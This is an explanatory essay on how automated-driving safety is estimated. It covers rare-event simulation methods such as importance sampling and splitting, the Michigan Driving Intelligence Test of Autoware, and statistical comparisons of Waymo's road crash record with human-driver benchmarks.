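Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide situations into classes and weight the failure probability of each class by how often vehicles encounter it. If the software has passed t tests in a class without a failure, they estimate its failure probability there as 1 / (t + 2). Here is the calculation with invented numbers for two cities:

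| Class of encounter | Tests passed | Estimated failure probability | Share in city A | Share in city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 9,998 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 60% |
| Half-hidden, daylight | 998 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 30% |
| Half-hidden, dusk | 98 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% |

The estimate is 2.8 failures per 10,000 encounters in city A and 13.6 in city B, almost five times as many, although the software and test results are the same. The shares also show where more testing would help. In city B, another 100 passes at dusk would lower the estimate to 8.6, while another 100 in plain view would hardly change it. Haensel and colleagues propose updating the shares with data from vehicles in service.

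Testers can simulate many trips through ordinary traffic and count the crashes. This can capture how a car and the traffic around it respond to each other over a whole trip, which a few classes cannot.

### Plain Monte Carlo simulation

In Monte Carlo simulation, the tester draws n episodes at random from the traffic model. If I(x) is 1 when episode x ends in a crash and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is the share of episodes with a crash:

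estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ)

When the true probability is p, the standard error as a fraction of p is

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np))

If the probability of a crash is one in a million per episode, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1 / (0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million episodes. These would contain about 100 crashes, and the precision depends almost entirely on the number of crashes. With 25 crashes, the relative standard error would be 20%.

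If each episode takes a minute to simulate, 1,000 computers would need about ten weeks to run 100 million episodes. The tester would have to repeat the run for the next version of the software.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the work by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of an episode in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. The crash probability is

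p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × I(x)

The second sum is an average over the altered traffic. The tester can therefore draw episodes from Q and count each crash as w = P/Q crashes instead of one:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

For example, a pedestrian might step into the road in one of 10,000 ordinary episodes, and the tester might raise this to one in ten. A crash in an episode where she steps out counts as 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 crashes. A crash in an episode where she stays on the kerb counts as 0.9999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 crashes, because the altered traffic makes these episodes slightly rarer than normal. The estimate is correct on average for any Q that gives every possible crash some chance of occurring.

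If the altered traffic produces the one-in-a-million crash in 1% of episodes, and every crash has the same weight, that weight must be 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001. The relative standard error is then √(0.99 / (0.01n)), which falls to 10% at 9,900 episodes. The tester still needs about 100 crashes, but gets them in roughly 10,000 episodes instead of 100 million.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used the method to estimate how often a simulated automated vehicle would crash when another vehicle changed lanes in front of it. The estimate took about 4,000 simulated miles, compared with 47 million in ordinary traffic. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driving system, as a black box, using a version of the method that learns how to alter the traffic as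 it runs.

### How an estimate can look precise and be wrong

Suppose the tester alters the traffic so that other cars cut in more dangerously, and cut-ins cause all the crashes in the last calculation. In five of every million ordinary episodes, the car also hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, but the tester has not changed how pedestrians behave. The true crash rate is therefore six per million.

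In 10,000 episodes, there is a 95% chance that no pedestrian crash occurs. If none occurs, the tester reports one crash per million episodes, with a standard error of 10%. If one does, its weight of about 1 adds 100 per million to the estimate, and the tester reports 101. Over many repetitions the results average six per million, as expected in theory, but no single test gives a result close to six.

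A tester can notice a single crash with a huge weight, but gets no warning when a whole type of crash is missing from the sample. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a simple case. As an illustration, suppose a car crashes if its position error is at least 4 standard deviations to the left or 3.6 to the right. A tester who knows only about the crashes on the left shifts the errors so that they average 4 standard deviations to the left. The estimate comes out near 32 per million, but the true figure is 191 per million, because most crashes come from large errors to the right, which the shifted simulation almost never produces. The paper also shows that as such failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the sample usually remains modest.

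If the tester knows the most likely crash of each type, the altered traffic can include episodes similar to each one. Nobody has a complete list of these crashes for a black box, but searches for failures can supply part of it. The altered traffic must be able to produce every type of crash those searches find.

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Arief, Bai and colleagues try to obtain an upper bound without a complete list. They train a neural network on a first batch of results to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that region. Their guarantee requires that moving any variable further in the dangerous direction never turns a failure into a pass. Cars can violate this condition. In the Michigan competency tests, Autoware avoided some pedestrians in high-risk cases only because it had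 already driven past them.

A simpler precaution is to draw some of the episodes from ordinary traffic. If a fraction ε of them are ordinary, no weight can exceed 1/ε, so if half are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2. But a test of 10,000 episodes would still probably contain none of the pedestrian crashes.

### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, avoids weights by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million crash might require passing through six levels of danger, each of which one in ten episodes from the previous level reaches. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) describes a version that defines the levels by time to collision. The procedure is as follows:

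1. The tester simulates 5,400 ordinary episodes and keeps the most dangerous tenth. The least dangerous of these sets the first level.
2. The software copies the 540 episodes and changes them at random, following the probabilities of ordinary traffic. It keeps only changed episodes that are still beyond the first level, until there are 5,400 again.
3. The most dangerous tenth of the new episodes sets the second level, and the process repeats until the last level is a crash.
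4. The crash probability is the product of the shares, here 0.1⁶.

Six levels of 5,400 episodes each, 32,400 in total, would give a relative standard error of 10% if the episodes were independent. The real error is larger because the copies resemble the episodes they came from.

Splitting doesn't require the tester to design altered traffic, but like the searches that use a danger score, it isn't guided towards failures that occur without a gradual rise in danger. All the copies may also descend from a few similar episodes, and Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can then underestimate the risk with no sign that the estimate is wrong, just as importance sampling can.

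### Altering only the manoeuvres that matter

Importance sampling becomes harder over a whole trip, because the weight of an episode is the product of P/Q for every decision the tester altered. Suppose these ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.1. With ten altered decisions per episode, 10,000 episodes are equivalent to about 3,900 equally weighted ones. With 100, they are equivalent to less than one.

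Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, address this by leaving nearly all of the traffic alone. At each moment, their software considers what every nearby vehicle might do. It multiplies how common each manoeuvre is by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. Only the vehicle with the highest total gets altered behaviour, and only at that moment. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) writes the altered distribution as

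q(x) = q(critical variables) × p(all other variables)

The second factor is the same as in ordinary traffic, so it cancels out of the weight.

A black-box car's reactions can't be known in advance, so the software uses a simple driving model in place of the car when it estimates the probability of a crash. If the model is a poor match, the test takes longer, but the estimate stays correct on average because Feng and colleagues draw some of the altered vehicle's manoeuvres from ordinary behaviour. But if the model handles a manoeuvre easily and the real car doesn't, the test may rarely produce that manoeuvre, and the tester may miss a type of crash.

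Feng and colleagues tried the method on two simulated cars on a motorway, in runs of 400 metres. It altered about six of the more than 350 manoeuvres that nearby vehicles made per mile. The safer car crashed in 4.6% of the altered runs, although in ordinary traffic it would have crashed in about one run in 6 million. If the runs had had equal weights, about 600 would have been enough to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Because the weights were unequal, the experiments took between 2,270 and 23,200 runs, depending on the settings. Testing in ordinary traffic took 141 million. The researchers could run both kinds of test because these cars took little computing power to simulate. The weighted crash rates matched those from ordinary traffic for all five types of crash, within the precision of the test.

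### The Driving Intelligence Test

The University of Michigan's Driving Intelligence Test applies this method to a complete Level 4 system in city traffic. Liu and colleagues published it with their competency tests in October 2026. The test car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which includes six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. Each episode ends when the car completes a lap or crashes.

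The other drivers choose their manoeuvres at random, with probabilities learned from recorded traffic. Recordings contain too few crashes to show how people cause them, so Liu and colleagues add human errors. At each time step, a driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can lead to dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and conflicts in roundabouts. The researchers then compare the simulated crashes with real crash statistics, multiply the probability of each kind of error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and rerun the simulation. They repeat this until the mix of crash types matches.

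The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that the simulation is realistic, but they had already used crash statistics to tune the error probabilities, so the match is at least partly a result of that tuning. Tuning the model on some roads and predicting the crashes on others would be a stronger test. The comparison is also rough because the simulation covers city driving at up to 30 mph, in daylight and good weather.

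Testing Autoware over about 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing and gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate includes crashes that other drivers caused. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan et al., 2025), which introduced the simulator, describes a crash in which Autoware braked to a stop after a car cut in, and a third vehicle rear-ended Autoware as it slowly pulled away.

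The conclusion that Autoware is far less safe than a human driver is more reliable than the exact crash rate. Sun and colleagues reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles from about 6,000 episodes, also in 936 hours, which was over 2,000 times the human rate they used, 1.86 per million miles. The 3.01 figure first appeared in a May 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues. Autoware failed the cut-in competency test in that preprint but passed it in the 2026 version, so the crash rate may describe an older version of the software or the test than the competency results do.

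Liu and colleagues also print a formula for the altered traffic that doesn't match their description of it. They describe the altered vehicle's behaviour as a mixture of ordinary and dangerous manoeuvres, but the formula contains only the dangerous part and multiplies it by 3,000, which can't produce valid probabilities. Readers therefore can't use the formula to check the weights.

Autoware's crash rate was also easy to measure because it was high. At three crashes per thousand miles, plain Monte Carlo simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a system as safe as a human driver, the simulation would need about 33 million miles, so the test would depend much more on choosing the altered traffic well. The motorway experiment covered crash rates that low, but only for simple driving models.

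### Faults that appeared during the laps

The test also exposed faults that the researchers hadn't known to look for. In a small roundabout, another vehicle sometimes edged into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance, which triggered a software error, and the car got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in certain positions relative to each other, so a fixed set of scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who proposed a fix that solved the problem. The crash rate would need to be estimated again for the repaired software.

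Autoware also crashed several times because, when it had the right of way, it didn't react to aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. It once stopped during a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation the manual already listed.

### What bypassing perception leaves out

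The simulator gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, as in the competency tests. The rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles therefore reflects Autoware's predictions, decisions and control, but not perception errors or the uncertainty they cause.

This hardly affects the conclusion for a system as poor as Autoware, since perception errors would probably make the crash rate even worse, but it could determine whether a good system passes. Suppose bad decisions cause one crash per 10 million miles. Under the same assumptions about exposure and compensation as before, a detector that just meets the earlier target of one critical miss per 10,000 encounters would add one crash per 20 million miles, raising the total rate by half.

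Testers can add artificial errors, such as missed pedestrians and misplaced boxes, to the true positions. The errors have to occur in the right situations and last a realistic time, because clustered misses are more dangerous than scattered ones.

### How testers validate a simulator

Testers usually check a simulator's parts first. They can brake a real car on a track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. To check the simulated sensors, they can recreate a recorded street in the simulator, run the same detector on the recording and the simulation, and compare what it misses in each kind of encounter. To check the simulated traffic, Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of driving and compared the speeds and the gaps between vehicles with recordings. Their model matched the recordings closely, whereas two well-known traffic models, tuned on data from other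 places, produced clearly unnatural distributions.

A simulator that matches ordinary driving well can still misjudge how often crashes happen, because small errors matter most near a crash. Suppose that in simulation, a car's smallest clearance during a difficult manoeuvre is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.25 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The simulated car hits something in 3.4 of every million manoeuvres. If the simulated brakes stop the car 25 centimetres too early, the real mean clearance is only 2 metres, and the real car hits something in 32 of every million. An error that few people would notice in a video therefore makes the simulator underestimate the collision rate by a factor of about nine.

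Testers should therefore also compare complete dangerous encounters. On the Mcity track, Liu and colleagues had Autoware drive a real Lincoln MKZ among simulated vehicles. They observed crashes consistent with those in the full simulation, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. This is useful evidence about the car's motion, but not about whether the virtual drivers behave like people, because the same traffic model controlled them. The researchers bypassed perception here too.

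Human behaviour is the hardest part to validate. Recordings of people driving among other human drivers may not show how they would act around a driverless car, for example if they learn that it always gives way.

### What sensor simulation and world models have changed

An end-to-end system may not accept a list of true positions as input, so closed-loop simulations of such systems depend on simulated sensor data. Sun and colleagues designed their traffic simulator to work with CARLA, which can supply these data, but they used true positions for their crash-rate estimate. On the track, the Michigan researchers can insert virtual vehicles into the real car's camera images.

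Learned world models generate the video itself, including how the scene changes when the car steers or brakes. The video can look very realistic, but in 2025 Sun and colleagues found that such models often produced implausible behaviour and vehicle motion, and that these errors became more common as a simulation went on. This limited the models to short scenes, whereas a crash-rate test needs whole trips. By October 2026, Liu and colleagues considered world models promising and named NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos as possible additions to their test, but wrote that closing the gap with reality would take more research.

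Importance sampling is also difficult with a world model, because the tester has to know how probable each event is in both ordinary and altered traffic, and a realistic video doesn't include those probabilities. One solution is to simulate road users' behavior with a conventional traffic model and use the world model only to generate the images. However, the altered traffic would concentrate on dangerous moments, which are scarce in the recordings used to train world models, so the images are likely to be least reliable in the situations the test uses most.

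### How simulator error enters the final interval

The standard error of a simulation describes only the uncertainty from running a limited number of episodes. The real crash rate is

real rate = simulated rate × c

where c is a correction for everything the simulator gets wrong. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their variances on that scale add up. Here are the 95% intervals for a simulated rate of one crash per million miles, if c is probably between 0.5 and 2:

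| Episodes | Sampling error only | With simulator error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.5 to 2.0 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes makes the first interval much narrower but barely changes the second. Beyond a certain point, the tester learns more from another week of track testing than from another million episodes.

Some simulator errors cancel out when an automated driving system (ADS) is compared with simulated human drivers. If the virtual drivers around them are too aggressive, both will crash too often, but the ratio of their crash rates may still be about right. Errors in sensor simulation don't cancel out, because they affect only the ADS.

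The best way to estimate c is to compare earlier predictions with what happened on the road. Suppose the simulator predicted 25 minor crashes for the miles that the previous software version drove, and there were 40. The estimate of c is then 1.6, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.2. Applying this estimate to the new version assumes that the simulator is wrong by the same factor for both versions. Applying it to serious crashes also assumes that the factor is the same for minor and serious crashes, and serious crashes are so rare that the company may have no road data to check this.

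## Inferring risk from miles driven on public roads

Crash data from public roads need no correction for simulator error, because the traffic, weather and sensors are real. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so the assessor has few to count. Those few also come from earlier versions of the software, on streets where the company chose to operate.

### How many miles without a death

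The usual model treats crashes as independent events with a constant rate λ per mile. The number of events in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is

P(no events) = exp(−λn)

If a fleet has had no events, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses an equivalent formula. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 3.0 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

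Any death makes the requirement longer, because the upper bound rises with the number of events:

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to show 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A system whose true death rate is a fifth of the human rate still has a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles to observe. Showing that a fleet is safer than humans when its true rate is only 20% lower takes about 5 billion miles.

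Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months. A company can now drive that far, but Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying the public, so the evidence came too late to justify releasing the cars.

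The formula also assumes that crashes are independent. If one software fault causes several crashes across the fleet in the same week, the Poisson bound understates the true uncertainty.

### Starting from a prior belief

Unlike the Poisson bound, Bayesian inference uses what the assessor knew before road testing began. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible crash rate (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the road data. When the data contain no more than two deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete prior.

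*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a limited belief instead of a full prior distribution, such as 90% confidence that the car has met an engineering goal. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

In their main example, the goal ε is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and the claim is that the rate is no higher than the human rate p. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence in the goal, and the car drives n miles without a death, the worst prior allows only two possibilities. Either the car just meets the goal, with probability θ, or it is very slightly worse than a human driver, with probability 1 − θ. The second possibility is the worst case because such a car is unacceptable, yet it is the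 unacceptable car most likely to get through the miles without a death. The final confidence is

confidence = θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)]

With θ at 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. The good car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the bad one has a 47% chance. Driving that far without a death therefore raises the odds to about 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence.

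| Prior confidence in the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated the rows for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the same formula. The prior reduces the miles required only if the assessor starts out more than about 50% confident that the vehicle meets the goal. Below that, the method requires more driving than Kalra and Paddock's formula does. At 95% it requires none, because the assessor already has the confidence the test requires.

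The 206-million-mile reduction in required driving is only as sound as the argument for being 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is a strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the record of similar systems and on a safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and is simple enough to verify. They also show that no number of death-free miles can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about any risk below it.

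A death raises the required mileage much more here than in the Poisson calculation. With the 90% prior, the total rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical bound rises from 275 million to 435 million. The worst prior now supposes that a car which meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal. That floor is the lowest death rate the assessor thinks possible, given that tyres and engines can also fail. Nobody can measure it, but raising it to one death in 10¹¹ miles reduces the requirement to about 710 million miles.

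An assessment meant to be conservative can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues point out that no single prior is the worst case for every question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound may give too optimistic an estimate of the average death rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with coarse data. For example, a monitor might make 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records only four failures without their type, an assessor who tries to treat the total conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

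### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with a benchmark, the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55. The benchmark was therefore 55 / 0.9482 = 58 crashes, and Waymo had 3. The percentages for individual cities imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

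For a count of three, the exact 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. At the lower limit, there is a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more crashes, and at the upper limit a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, which is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
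|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The human counts come from billions of miles, so chance variation in them hardly matters. The intervals don't account for error from a poorly chosen benchmark. For the injury crashes, that error could be larger than the sampling error.

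With only three serious crashes, how each one is classified matters. Waymo counts a crash as serious when the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks the crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. In June 2026, an SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If that crash is missing from the three, adding it changes the reduction to 93%, with an interval of 82% to 98%, and the conclusion would still hold after several such corrections.

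The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes (88 against 169), which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The impressive pedestrian figure combines people in plain view with people who step out from behind vans, so it doesn't show how the car handles the second, harder case.

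Raw crash counts can mislead because they don't account for miles driven. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crashes per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Many reported crashes are also trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

### Too few deaths to settle the fatality rate

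Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 1.09.

Waymo vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph struck several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Other road users appear to have caused both crashes, but the human benchmark also includes vehicles that someone else hit.

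The national death rate is a poor benchmark for these two crashes because it counts deaths and includes rural roads and freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has published a closer benchmark. On non-freeway streets in four areas where Waymo operates, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

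If Waymo has had only the two fatal crashes described above, its rate is a third of the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes to 21% more. Human drivers with an average of six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The data therefore suggest that Waymo's rate is lower but do not establish it.

If Waymo's true rate is a third of the human one, about 415 million miles would give it an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and it could reach that distance in early 2027. A few more deaths would delay this. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. The comparison doesn't include that crash, which happened after its June cut-off and outside its five cities.

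Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company's own simulator and covers only crashes that humans get into, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

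### The IIHS comparison

The IIHS study from July 2026, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared crashes in a different way. Until June 2025, companies had to report even slight contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers often leave minor crashes unreported. Waymo deals with this by raising the human injury count. Teoh and colleagues instead removed automated vehicles' minor crashes:

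1. They took 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles.
2. They dropped incidents off public roads, with the automation switched off, or too trivial to be a crash. After this and the loss of two incomplete reports, 736 remained.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and kept both.
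4. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. It had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, the rates were 0.28 for Waymo and about 1.5 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%.

Waymo's own analysis gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Both rates are more than twice those in the IIHS analysis, but the reduction is almost the same, at 82%. Waymo's analysis adds the injuries that human drivers didn't report, while the IIHS analysis removes the Waymo crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported. We would expect the reductions to differ more if either correction were badly wrong, although both analyses rely partly on the same federal reports and on mileage that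 Waymo supplied.

Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate of 3.60 per million miles, 3% above the human rate of 3.48. But that rate comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so we can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

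Estimates for other small groups of crashes are just as uncertain. Based on three crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's later count of injured cyclists, 9 against an expected 65, is much more informative.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

**Road type and speed.** Both comparisons exclude freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common on dense streets, while IIHS used whole urban areas. The difference is largest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Adjusting for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo's benchmark reflects central San Francisco, while the IIHS figure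 covers a region that includes Oakland.

The way the benchmark is weighted changes the result. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its benchmark, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, with an interval from about 4% to 58%. Some of this gap arises because the two figures cover different kinds of crash. For injury crashes there, IIHS found a reduction of about 76%. Waymo's weighting seems fairer for a service that operates mostly in the busy centre, but it makes the benchmark depend on a model of how risk varies from street to street.

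Speed is harder to adjust for. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder, so Waymo's record on serious injuries could overstate how safely it drives. Adjusting for this would require human mileage by speed limit, which nobody has. Waymo's weighting by location partly compensates by comparing similar neighbourhoods, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day.

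An estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises its benchmark to account for them. The true share may vary by city. Without the adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%, so the adjustment can't account for most of the difference between Waymo and the benchmark. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes its reductions in those categories look smaller than they are.

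A more basic error is to compare crashed vehicles with crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Nationally, the police record 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the company's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high relative to the national rate.

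Critics say that comparing Waymo's cars with old cars mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce all crashes by roughly 12%, far less than the 82% reduction in the article's title. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, tested the objection more directly. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's reply is convincing on this point, even though the company took part in the study.

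Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, and the company says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock report that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, 10% distraction and 2.5% fatigue, with some overlap. As a rough estimate, if attentive drivers had half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver, the expected number over Waymo's miles would fall from 58 to 29. Waymo's three serious crashes would then be a 90% reduction, with an interval of 70% to 98%. So Waymo probably has fewer serious crashes per mile than attentive drivers too, unless the benchmark is wrong in some other way.

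Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate, because one measures a system against how people actually drive and the other against how well they could drive. They also warn that having a lower crash rate than human drivers isn't enough to make a system "safe".

Neither comparison considers who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Counting only crashes that Waymo caused would therefore lower its crash rate, but the human benchmark would also have to exclude crashes that the human drivers didn't cause. It could also hide a real problem, since a car that brakes for no good reason can provoke a crash that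 is blamed on the driver behind.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo vehicles ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than they ran into the back of a human-driven car, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. There is no sign that Waymo's braking causes more of these crashes than human braking does, but the 40% reduction could be due to chance.

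Driving without passengers probably lowers Waymo's injury count somewhat, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the miles that Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82% as well, which empty cars can't explain.

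### New cities and new software

All of these figures describe past driving in particular places. Waymo operates in many more cities than the five in its comparison, and there is very little evidence for a new city at first. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 with no serious crashes, which it lists as a reduction of 100%. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's crash rate therefore includes a rate nearly double the human one.

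Software updates create a similar problem. Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few for each. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes from the present 0.011 per million miles, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the change would need roughly 800 million miles, or about four years of driving at the current pace. The same test on injury crashes of any severity would need about 13 million miles, which Waymo drives in less than a month. Counting all injury crashes can therefore give a useful early warning, but it would not reveal an update that makes only the rare, severe crashes more common.

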